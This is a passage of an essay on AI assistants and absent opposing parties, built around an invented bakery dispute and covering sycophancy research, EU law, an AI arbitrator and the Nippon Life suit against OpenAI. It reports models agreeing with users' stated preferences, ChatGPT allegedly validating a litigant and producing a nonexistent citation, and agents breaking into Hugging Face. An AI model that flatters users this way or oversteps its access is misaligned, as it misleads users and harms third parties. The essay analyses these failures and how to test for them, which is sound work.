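A report goes to the developer, who may use it to improve a later model, but it has no effect on the letter to Lee. Dana is also more likely to report an answer that criticised her than one that called Lee a thief. Lee would report the accusation but never sees the answer that contains it.

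The assistant should reconsider if Dana produces a bank statement. Merely repeating that Lee stole the money gives the assistant no new information about the bakery, but it may give in anyway, as the models in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests tended to do. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) measured how far a user's wording can sway a model's response within a single message.

The study gave 106 models 20 everyday choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow and whether to rent or buy a home, and allowed only yes or no answers. Parikh asked about both options in turn so that any bias toward one option would cancel out. When the user asked neutrally whether Luna was the better choice, the models answered yes 48 per cent of the time on average. When the user first said they had settled on Luna, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106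 models.

Asking for confirmation had a different effect. On average, models agreed 41 per cent of the time when asked, "Luna is the better choice, right?" Compared with the neutral question, 35 models agreed significantly less often and 8 significantly more often, and within most model families the newer releases were more resistant. But replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised the average to 68 per cent. One OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna (the name is unrelated to the cat's), agreed 28 percentage points less often when the user asked it to confirm the choice and 48 points more often when the user announced it.

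Parikh concludes that the models react to the form of the request, because a model that discounted leading questions in general would give the same answer to all of these. A red team that tested only "right?" might decide that the developer had fixed the problem, but Dana could still write "I've decided this was theft. Was it?" and get a yes.

The size of these effects depends on how the neutral question is worded. When the user asked "Should I go with Luna?" instead, 71 per cent of answers were yes, and the confident version lowered agreement by 17 points rather than 7. The choices also differ from accusations, because someone who has settled on Luna has revealed which name she is likely to be happy with, so agreeing with her may be sensible. Dana's decision to believe that Lee stole the money is much weaker evidence that he did. And because each test was a single message, the study doesn't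 show how far Dana could move the assistant by arguing with it over a long conversation.

Lee can't use any of these features because nobody tells him that the conversation took place. Sometimes there are good reasons not to tell an opponent, such as a risk to the user's safety. Several assistants let users share a link to a conversation, so Dana could send one to Lee. He could then object to the words "without asking" before she sent anything else, but only if she chose to share it.

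### Rights against automated decisions

Some laws give rights to the person a decision affects, even if somebody else operates the system. Suppose the bakery were in Dublin. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A typical example is an online lender's decision to reject an applicant without human involvement. The regulation allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

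That is much of what Lee wants. He could add facts, deny Dana's, and argue for a different standard, but he would do so after the decision, to the organisation that made it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including ones for hiring and credit scoring, even if a human makes the final choice. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation might help them find grounds for a challenge, but Article 86 doesn't give them a right to contest the decision.

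In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) gives December 2027 as the new date for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers. Article 86's right to an explanation is in a separate chapter on remedies and still appears to start in August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed. Anyone who asks for an explanation before December 2027 may therefore be told that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

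Neither right would normally help Lee, even in Dublin. The assistant advises Dana, but she decides whether to send the letter or lock Lee out. Her decision therefore falls outside Article 22, which covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A general chat assistant that helps with a letter is also unlikely to be one of the high-risk systems covered by Article 86.

Lee's best argument would come from a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Lee could say that Dana likewise simply did what the assistant told her. This would be hard to prove, because Dana knows the bakery, has her own reasons to be angry and can ignore the advice.

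He would have a stronger case if software acted without Dana. If a bank's fraud system froze his access automatically, or she gave an AI agent control of the account and it locked him out, no human would have made the decision. But he would still have to find out that software was responsible, and a demand letter drafted by an AI assistant looks much like any other.

### An arbitrator that hears from both sides

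The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private alternatives to lawsuits, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It trained the system on more than 1,500 of its arbitrators' past decisions in construction cases. The system handles only construction disputes between two parties who rely entirely on documents. Suppose the association opened it to bakery disputes and Dana wanted to claim the $12,000.

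Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both owners would have to consent. If their partnership agreement didn't already provide for arbitration by the association, both would have to sign an arbitration agreement before Dana could file. Even if it did, Lee could refuse the AI procedure, and the case would move to the association's ordinary one. By accepting the AI procedure, they would agree to let the system make a preliminary decision and have a human arbitrator review it.

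Dana would pay $2,500, outline the dispute and state what she wanted. The platform would notify Lee, who would have ten business days to agree and respond. Dana would then have ten business days to submit her arguments and evidence, Lee would have ten to answer, and Dana ten more to reply. The system and the human arbitrator may consider only what the parties submit.

Lee could make all six of his possible contributions in this procedure. He could report what the bookkeeper told him, attach any message that proved it, explain the oven repair, argue that the March agreement was enough consent, and point out what would happen to the wages. He could also settle, because the rules let the parties pause the case for 30 days to try.

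Dana could reply with new evidence, and Lee could answer that reply only if he had made a counterclaim, perhaps for the rest of the loan, and only about that counterclaim. If he agreed to the procedure and then sent nothing, the case would go ahead. The American Arbitration Association's January update, *AI Arbitrator* (2026), explains that the platform points out missing material to the human arbitrator. Lee's silence could reasonably count against him, as in Shin's model, because this time he would have had notice.

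The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal sources, and each side can correct the summary of its own case. The system then summarises the whole dispute, with a timeline and a list of the key issues, and both sides can comment, according to *AI Arbitrator*, a guide on the association's website. If the timeline read "Lee took $12,000", Lee could ask the human arbitrator to change it to "Lee withdrew $12,000 against the loan".

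The system then analyses the key issues, gets feedback from the human arbitrator and drafts an award. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The parties don't see any of these steps. If the system misread the March email and the arbitrator missed the mistake, Lee would learn about it only from the final award. After that, the arbitrator can correct clerical, typographical and calculation errors but can't reconsider the decision.

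Mondaq warns that a first draft tends to set the tone and substance of the final version, so the human arbitrator may change it less than the rules allow. Arbitrators in ordinary cases don't usually show the parties their drafts either, but a human wrote them. Mondaq also points out that the system chooses the human arbitrator by unpublished criteria. The rules partly offset this by letting either side object to the arbitrator on grounds such as bias, which leads to a replacement.

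The procedure would suit the bakery badly. It has no hearing where anyone could question the bookkeeper, and Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) reports that cases turning on witness testimony or credibility are not eligible. It is also too slow, because Lee has to pay the staff on Friday and the association expects a case to take 30–45 days with the tool, down from 60–75, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*.

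There is little experience to judge it by so far. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI arbitrator had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The association's website describes "early results" of 20 to 25 per cent faster resolution and cost savings of at least 35 per cent. But Quinn Emanuel gave nearly the same figures when it reported that there had been no awards, so they probably come from tests. The website doesn't give a number of awards, so it is unclear whether the tool has issued any since. In November, Mayer Brown still described it as limited to construction disputes, although the association had planned to extend it during the year.

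The law may also restrict AI drafting. From January 2027, a California statute will forbid arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI, and a Quebec court has already annulled an award on similar grounds. Mayer Brown treats it as an open question whether a human who reviews and signs an AI draft is delegating part of the decision. If courts decide that it is delegation, the association could have a human write the first draft and keep the notice, the exchange of submissions and the corrected summaries, so Lee would lose very little.

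### The same software with one party

In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association announced a second product, the Resolution Simulator, for a party who wants to know how an arbitrator might decide a dispute. Its customer page, *Resolution Simulator*, gave August as the launch date for commercial and construction cases. According to the association (2026), the simulator uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI arbitrator. The main difference is that one party supplies the material for both sides.

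| | AI arbitrator | Resolution Simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lee's consent | Required | Not required |
| Who submits Lee's case | Lee | Dana |
| Who checks the summaries | Dana and Lee | Dana |
| Human arbitrator | Reviews and signs the award | None |
| Result | An award, binding unless the parties agree otherwise | A simulated decision with no legal force |

The simulator, which the association calls "neutral by design", may well weigh the two sets of documents without favouring either, but Dana would choose what went into both. If she made an honest effort, she would include the March email and write the best argument she could for Lee. The result might then show her that her case was weaker than she had thought, which could save both owners a lot of money. But it would not include the bookkeeper. Dana could get a reasoned decision in her favour, with references to the evidence, and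 turn down a fair offer because of it.

The association also suggests using the simulator during an arbitration. By then Dana might have Lee's actual answer and could upload it, including the part about the bookkeeper. The result would be much more reliable, even though the software was the same. A red team that studied the software's policy could not predict which of the two results Dana would get, because that depends on whether Lee has answered her.

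### When the opponent appears afterwards

An American subsidiary of the Japanese insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI over help ChatGPT gave the insurer's opponent. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) summarises the complaint. Graciela Dela Torre, who had carpal tunnel syndrome, sued Nippon Life after it stopped her disability benefits. She settled in January 2024 and signed a release giving up any future claims.

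A year later, she suspected that the settlement had overlooked important facts. Her lawyer replied that it contained no errors and that the release prevented her from reopening the case. According to the complaint, she uploaded this correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and ChatGPT said she was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. ChatGPT also allegedly produced the argument that her lawyer had pressed her to sign a blank signature page.

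The court refused to reopen the case in February 2025. By then Dela Torre had filed a new lawsuit against another insurer, and she later added Nippon Life to it. According to the complaint, ChatGPT helped with at least 44 court filings, while Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, puts the number at more than 60. One of the filings cited a case that does not exist.

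Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026, accusing it of interfering with the settlement, assisting an abuse of the legal process and practising law without a licence. The insurance company wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, Brown (2026) reports in *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure*. It also wants an order to stop OpenAI from giving Dela Torre legal assistance or practising law in Illinois.

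OpenAI answered in May that ChatGPT cannot practise law because it is a tool, not a person. It also argued that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require, and that ChatGPT improves access to justice for people without lawyers. The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance’s U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026) notes that OpenAI banned using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice in October 2025, but this was months after the motion to reopen.

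Nippon Life replied that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, and that OpenAI showed it in how it trained the model. It also noted that OpenAI had described the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which fits poorly with the claim that a language model merely predicts words. But Kalish observes that the insurer sued under an old Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals, although a 1917 law against corporations providing legal services looks like the obvious fit. The case was still pending in October 2026, and OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss it.

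If the allegations are true, they are a stronger argument for better testing than for including an opponent. The decisive fact was the release. Dela Torre knew about it and, according to the complaint, so did ChatGPT. ChatGPT could therefore have told her that her lawyer was probably right without hearing from Nippon Life. A red team could use invented settlements to test for this failure, and could also test for made-up citations. Hearing from the other side could have helped with the blank signature page, because her lawyer could have given another account of how she came to sign it.

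Nippon Life also had better protection than Lee would. It had no notice of the conversations, but court rules gave it notice of the resulting filings and a chance to respond. The judge refused to reopen the case, so the insurer mainly lost what it spent defending itself, which it puts at $300,000 according to National Law Review's *Are AI Tools Practicing Law?* (2026). More opponents may face such costs. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18 per cent of filings by people without lawyers. By contrast, no judge would consider Dana's request before she locked Lee out of the account. Suing an AI company afterwards would probably cost him far more than $12,000.

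Dela Torre is not a defendant in the suit against OpenAI. The account of what she asked ChatGPT and why she kept filing comes from the company she was fighting, and the court may never hear her version unless someone calls her as a witness.

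## When is an opposing party needed, and when would one do harm?

If Dana had gone to a lawyer instead of an AI assistant, nobody would expect the lawyer to phone Lee before advising her. Advisers work for one person and keep that person's secrets. They must be honest with the other side, but they don't have to hear its case. Lee can find an adviser of his own, and if the quarrel reaches a court or an arbitrator, he will be heard there. On this view, nobody needs to speak for Lee in Dana's conversation with the assistant.

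This objection holds for much of what assistants do. But besides advice, Dana wants to know who is in the right and wants Lee locked out of the account, which an assistant with access to the bank's website could do itself.

### Adviser, judge and actor

As an adviser, the assistant explains Dana's options and helps her pursue the one she picks. It has little reason to hear from Lee before drafting a demand letter, because Dana would use the letter to ask him for his side.

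The comparison with a lawyer is a little generous to the assistant, though, because a lawyer can phone the bookkeeper. Most quarrels also never reach a court, so Lee may never get his later hearing, and Dana may stop speaking to him. An assistant that remembers its users may even become more likely to agree with them when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on claims that called for correction or caution. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. The profiles were synthetic and unusually clear about people's views, so the effect on real users is probably smaller.

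A good adviser would therefore want to know Lee's answer for Dana's own sake, because she will look foolish if he replies to her letter with a copy of the March email.

When Dana asks who is in the right, the assistant is closer to a judge, which is what Caputo compares language models to. The comparison fits how the models reach an answer, but a judge's answer also binds people. Dana's friends give her their opinions after hearing only her side, and nobody thinks this wrongs Lee. Hearing Lee's side matters more when other people rely on the verdict. If Dana forwards it to the staff as proof that Lee is a thief, or if both owners have agreed to accept it, Lee has a much stronger claim to be heard.

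The claim is usually strongest when the assistant acts, as it would by locking Lee out. In the earlier example, waiting was the better choice but still carried an expected damage of 0.7. If Lee's answer would settle the matter, Dana could always choose correctly after hearing him, so hearing him is worth up to 0.7, minus any harm he could do in the meantime. That harm could be large if he is about to empty the account. Dana might then ask the bank to require both owners' signatures on large withdrawals for a few days, which would protect the money and still let Lee pay the staff.

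The need for an opposing party depends more on how much harm Lee would suffer before he could answer, and whether anyone could undo it, than on whether the case involves advice, judgment or action. A temporary limit on withdrawals is an action, but it would hurt him far less than advice that led Dana to report him to the police.

### What the developers' guidelines say

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, says that Claude acts on behalf of its "principals": Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and users. Claude should give weight to other people's interests but doesn't act for them. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party "without representing their interests".

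This is essentially the adviser's role, with limits. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. Anthropic also considers direct harm generally worse than helping with harm that someone else chooses to do. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. By that standard, it is worse for Claude to lock Lee out than to tell Dana how to do it.

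If Claude finds evidence during a task that the business it is working for is committing a massive fraud, Anthropic generally prefers that it raise concerns or decline to continue, because Claude may not know of an innocent explanation, often can't check, and could be the target of a deliberate deception. That guidance is about acting against the wishes of the people Claude works for, so it does not directly cover a lockout that Dana has requested. But the reasons for caution apply equally well, because Dana's request doesn't make an innocent explanation for the withdrawal any less likely.

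OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Lee is not in the chain. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that a harmful instruction creates a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm. The model was to obey unless the instruction fell into a category that required a refusal or a safer answer.

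OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026 and organised it around five values, including care for the people its models' work affects. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes some of the new examples. In one, the user's friend has recently stopped drinking, and the model should write a birthday invitation for him without mentioning his sobriety. In another, a user wants a $150 airline fee waived by any means, and the model must not invent a death in the family, even though the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers.

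In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can point out the possible regret and help the user reflect, but should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. This would be a sensible way to handle Dana's letter.

The revision also affects how the model acts. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports clearer guidance on side effects and authorisation. But thezvi regrets that OpenAI has moved the control of side effects from the Spec's highest level to one that users can explicitly override. This may make little practical difference, since other rules against harm still apply. However, unpaid wages would be a side effect of locking Lee out, and Dana could presumably tell the assistant to go ahead anyway, even though the wages belong to the staff.

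OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. Even a model that followed either company's guidelines perfectly would protect Lee without hearing from him. That works for rules like the ban on inventing a bereavement, which the model can follow without knowing anything about the airline. It works less well for the lockout, because whether the lockout would wrong Lee depends partly on what the bookkeeper told him.

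### When telling the other side does harm

Suppose a user called Mara tells the assistant that her husband has hit her and reads her messages. She plans to leave on Thursday and wants to move half of their savings first. Any feature that invited him to give his side would warn him and might get her killed. In such cases, many courts can issue a protective order after hearing only the person in danger, and hold a full hearing soon afterwards.

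The absent person may also be the one in danger. A controlling husband could describe his wife as reckless with money and ask the assistant to cut off her access to their account. A rule against cutting anyone off without hearing from them would protect her, and the assistant could still help Mara, who wants to take her half and leave. Concern about abuse is therefore a strong reason not to notify people about conversations, but also a reason to be careful about cutting off anyone's access.

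Whistleblowers have a similar problem. If a nurse suspects that her clinic is billing for visits that never took place, telling the clinic would give it a chance to alter the records or fire her. The clinic may have an innocent explanation, but the nurse can report her suspicions to a regulator, who can secure the records before asking the clinic to explain. The assistant can help her separate what she saw from what she inferred.

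Even in less dangerous disputes, giving the other side a hearing can reveal some of the user's private information. Dana may have told the assistant that she is thinking of selling her share of the bakery. Lee doesn't need to know this to explain a withdrawal, so a message to him should mention only the $12,000 and the loan.

Confidentiality can even help the absent party. In *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, Freedman discusses a proposal by former judge Marvin Frankel to restrict lawyers' duty of confidentiality to benefit people who are not their clients. Dana would have a good reason not to mention the March email if her assistant might pass on what she said. If she trusts it to keep the conversation confidential, she may mention the email, and the assistant can then tell her that her accusation is weaker than she thought.

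Hearings also take time. Let *q* be the chance that the other person's answer would change what the user does, *L* the loss that the change would prevent, and *c* the burden of getting the answer, including any danger. A hearing is worthwhile when *qL* exceeds *c*. If two flatmates disagree about a $40 electricity bill and there is a 30 per cent chance that the absent one has a good answer, the hearing is worth at most $12, which is enough to justify a text message. For Mara, *c* is so large that no plausible answer from her husband could justify it. The formula does not cover Lee's complaint about standing.

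### The trouble with opponents

Even when it is safe to notify the opposing party, letting them take part may make things worse. The partisan law students in Lind and colleagues' experiment hid almost everything that hurt their clients, and a richer party can afford to look for more evidence. If Lee were a restaurant chain with a legal department and Dana a baker it had dismissed, letting the chain into Dana's conversation would give the stronger side one more place to argue.

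Freedman describes a conference of 25 prominent professionals, mostly lawyers and judges, who harshly criticised the adversary system but could not agree on a replacement. He defends the system less for its accuracy than for the dignity and rights of the individual. He contrasts American defence lawyers with Ma Rongjie, who represented Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, at her trial in China. She wanted a lawyer who would assert her innocence. Ma and his colleagues called no witnesses, cross-examined none of the prosecution's, and never met their clients, because Ma thought the police had already discarded any false evidence. In a Bulgarian treason trial, the defence lawyer ridiculed his own client's case. The client was executed, and the authorities later found that the verdict was wrong.

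These examples show how badly a defence can fail when the defender works for the other side. They don't show that partisan lawyers do better than a conscientious judge who questions both parties, which is the comparison critics such as Damaska care about. They also involve a government prosecuting one person, whereas Dana and Lee are roughly equal.

Freedman has a better argument for disputes like theirs. He observes that powerful people rarely negotiate unless they face a credible threat of a successful lawsuit. If so, taking away the weaker side's advocate would worsen inequality, and the better remedy is to help both sides. A free assistant would give the dismissed baker some of that help.

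He also cites research by John Mitchell on how defence lawyers improve police work. In one community, defence lawyers kept pointing out that drug cases rested on the word of a single officer. After four acquittals, the police started using hidden transmitters and marked money. Opponents in individual cases can therefore also improve a general policy by finding faults that the people who run it have missed or tolerated.

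### False balance

An assistant can also take an absent person's side too seriously. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list "false balance toward absent parties" as a form of sycophancy, in which a model hedges on a correct claim, or treats two unequal positions as equal, to avoid seeming dismissive of people who are not in the conversation. Suppose Lee had texted Dana that he had no right to the money and had spent it on a holiday. An assistant that read the text and still told her there were two sides to every story would be making this mistake.

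They also name the opposite fault, which is building on a one-sided story about someone absent. In one example, a landlord has ignored black mould for six months and the tenant's daughter has developed breathing problems. The tenant wants to destroy the landlord's ratings by posting reviews from several accounts. The recommended reply accepts that the anger makes sense, but objects to the fake reviews and suggests one honest review with documentation. It shows consideration for the landlord by refusing to help deceive people about him, without doubting the tenant or suggesting that the landlord may have had his reasons.

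A grader can recognise false balance only by knowing that the user's claim is correct. That is possible for claims about vaccines but not for most claims in private quarrels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label a statement such as "My boss yelled at me today" unverifiable and assume by default that it has some basis in reality. That seems a fair way to treat Dana's report that $12,000 left the account. Whether Lee had permission is a separate question, and doubting Dana's account of it is not false balance while nobody has heard from Lee or the bookkeeper.

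They also ask graders to rate the harm from wrongly agreeing with the user and the harm from wrongly challenging them. Making someone in Mara's position doubt what has happened to her would count as high harm. But the ratings cover harm to the user in the conversation, so harm to Lee would count only as far as it affected Dana, for example through friction between them.

Training a model against an automated grader might also make the model too critical. Human annotators found inappropriate agreement in 131 of 299 replies. The automated grader flagged all 131, plus 24 that most annotators considered acceptable.

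The assistant can reduce the risk of false balance by giving a specific reason for its doubt. Dana can answer a question like "Did the business owe him money?" If she says no and the records support her, the assistant should drop the point.

### What the two parties would not notice

Dana and Lee would each argue hard over their own case, but neither would have much reason to think about Mara. Fuller called a problem "polycentric" when each choice changes many others, and compared it to a spider web. Pulling one strand changes the tension throughout the web, and pulling twice as hard doesn't just double the changes, because a weak strand may snap. If courts had to set every price in an economy, a rise in the price of aluminium would affect the proper prices of dozens of steels and plastics, which would affect others in turn. A three-cent rise might even affect different people than a four-cent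 rise, so the court could not know whom to invite to the hearing.

The railway lawsuit he imagined hides such a problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a line has 200 crossings with warning signs, and that trains will kill five people at them over the next 30 years. Building an underpass involves blasting, which kills a worker at one site in 20. If the railway loses the suit over one crossing and then builds underpasses at all 200, ten workers will die to prevent five deaths at the crossings.

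Lee could win a similar ruling that requires AI assistants to notify anyone a user accuses of wrongdoing. Notice would have been fair to him, since he could have explained the $12,000 before Dana did anything. But suppose 10,000 users a month accuse someone they live or work with. In 3,000 of these cases, the accused person would give a good answer if notified. In 100, the user is secretly planning to leave a violent partner, and notice would expose the plan. If exposing one of those plans is worse than 30 mistaken accusations, the rule does more harm than good.

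A red team is well placed to discover this, because it tests the policy on people who would never appear in Lee's lawsuit. It could compare the rule with a milder one, under which the assistant never contacts anybody itself but, unless there are signs of danger, suggests that the user ask the other person. The testers should include messages from people in Mara's position who do not mention the violence, since an assistant can't recognise every such case from the text. Anthropic similarly asks Claude in its guidelines to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

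Policy-level testing has trouble measuring a rule's indirect effects. If assistants notified the people users accused, users would soon tell the assistants less, and the advice would get worse for everyone, including the accused. A developer can't fully measure that before release. Fuller thought courts could cope with such hidden effects if they were willing to revise precedents when new problems appeared. Developers can treat their rules the same way, and complaints from people like Lee would help them see which rules to revise.

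Fuller thought that only management and contract suited problems too polycentric for a court. A developer that sets one policy for millions of users is using management. Deciding how fast the bakery should repay Lee calls for contract. A larger instalment leaves less for wages and repairs, and if the bakers quit or the oven breaks, the bakery will have no income to pay the next instalment. Dana and Lee could go through the accounts together and agree on a schedule. Dana would need Lee there as a partner rather than an opponent, and the assistant could help them both with the sums.
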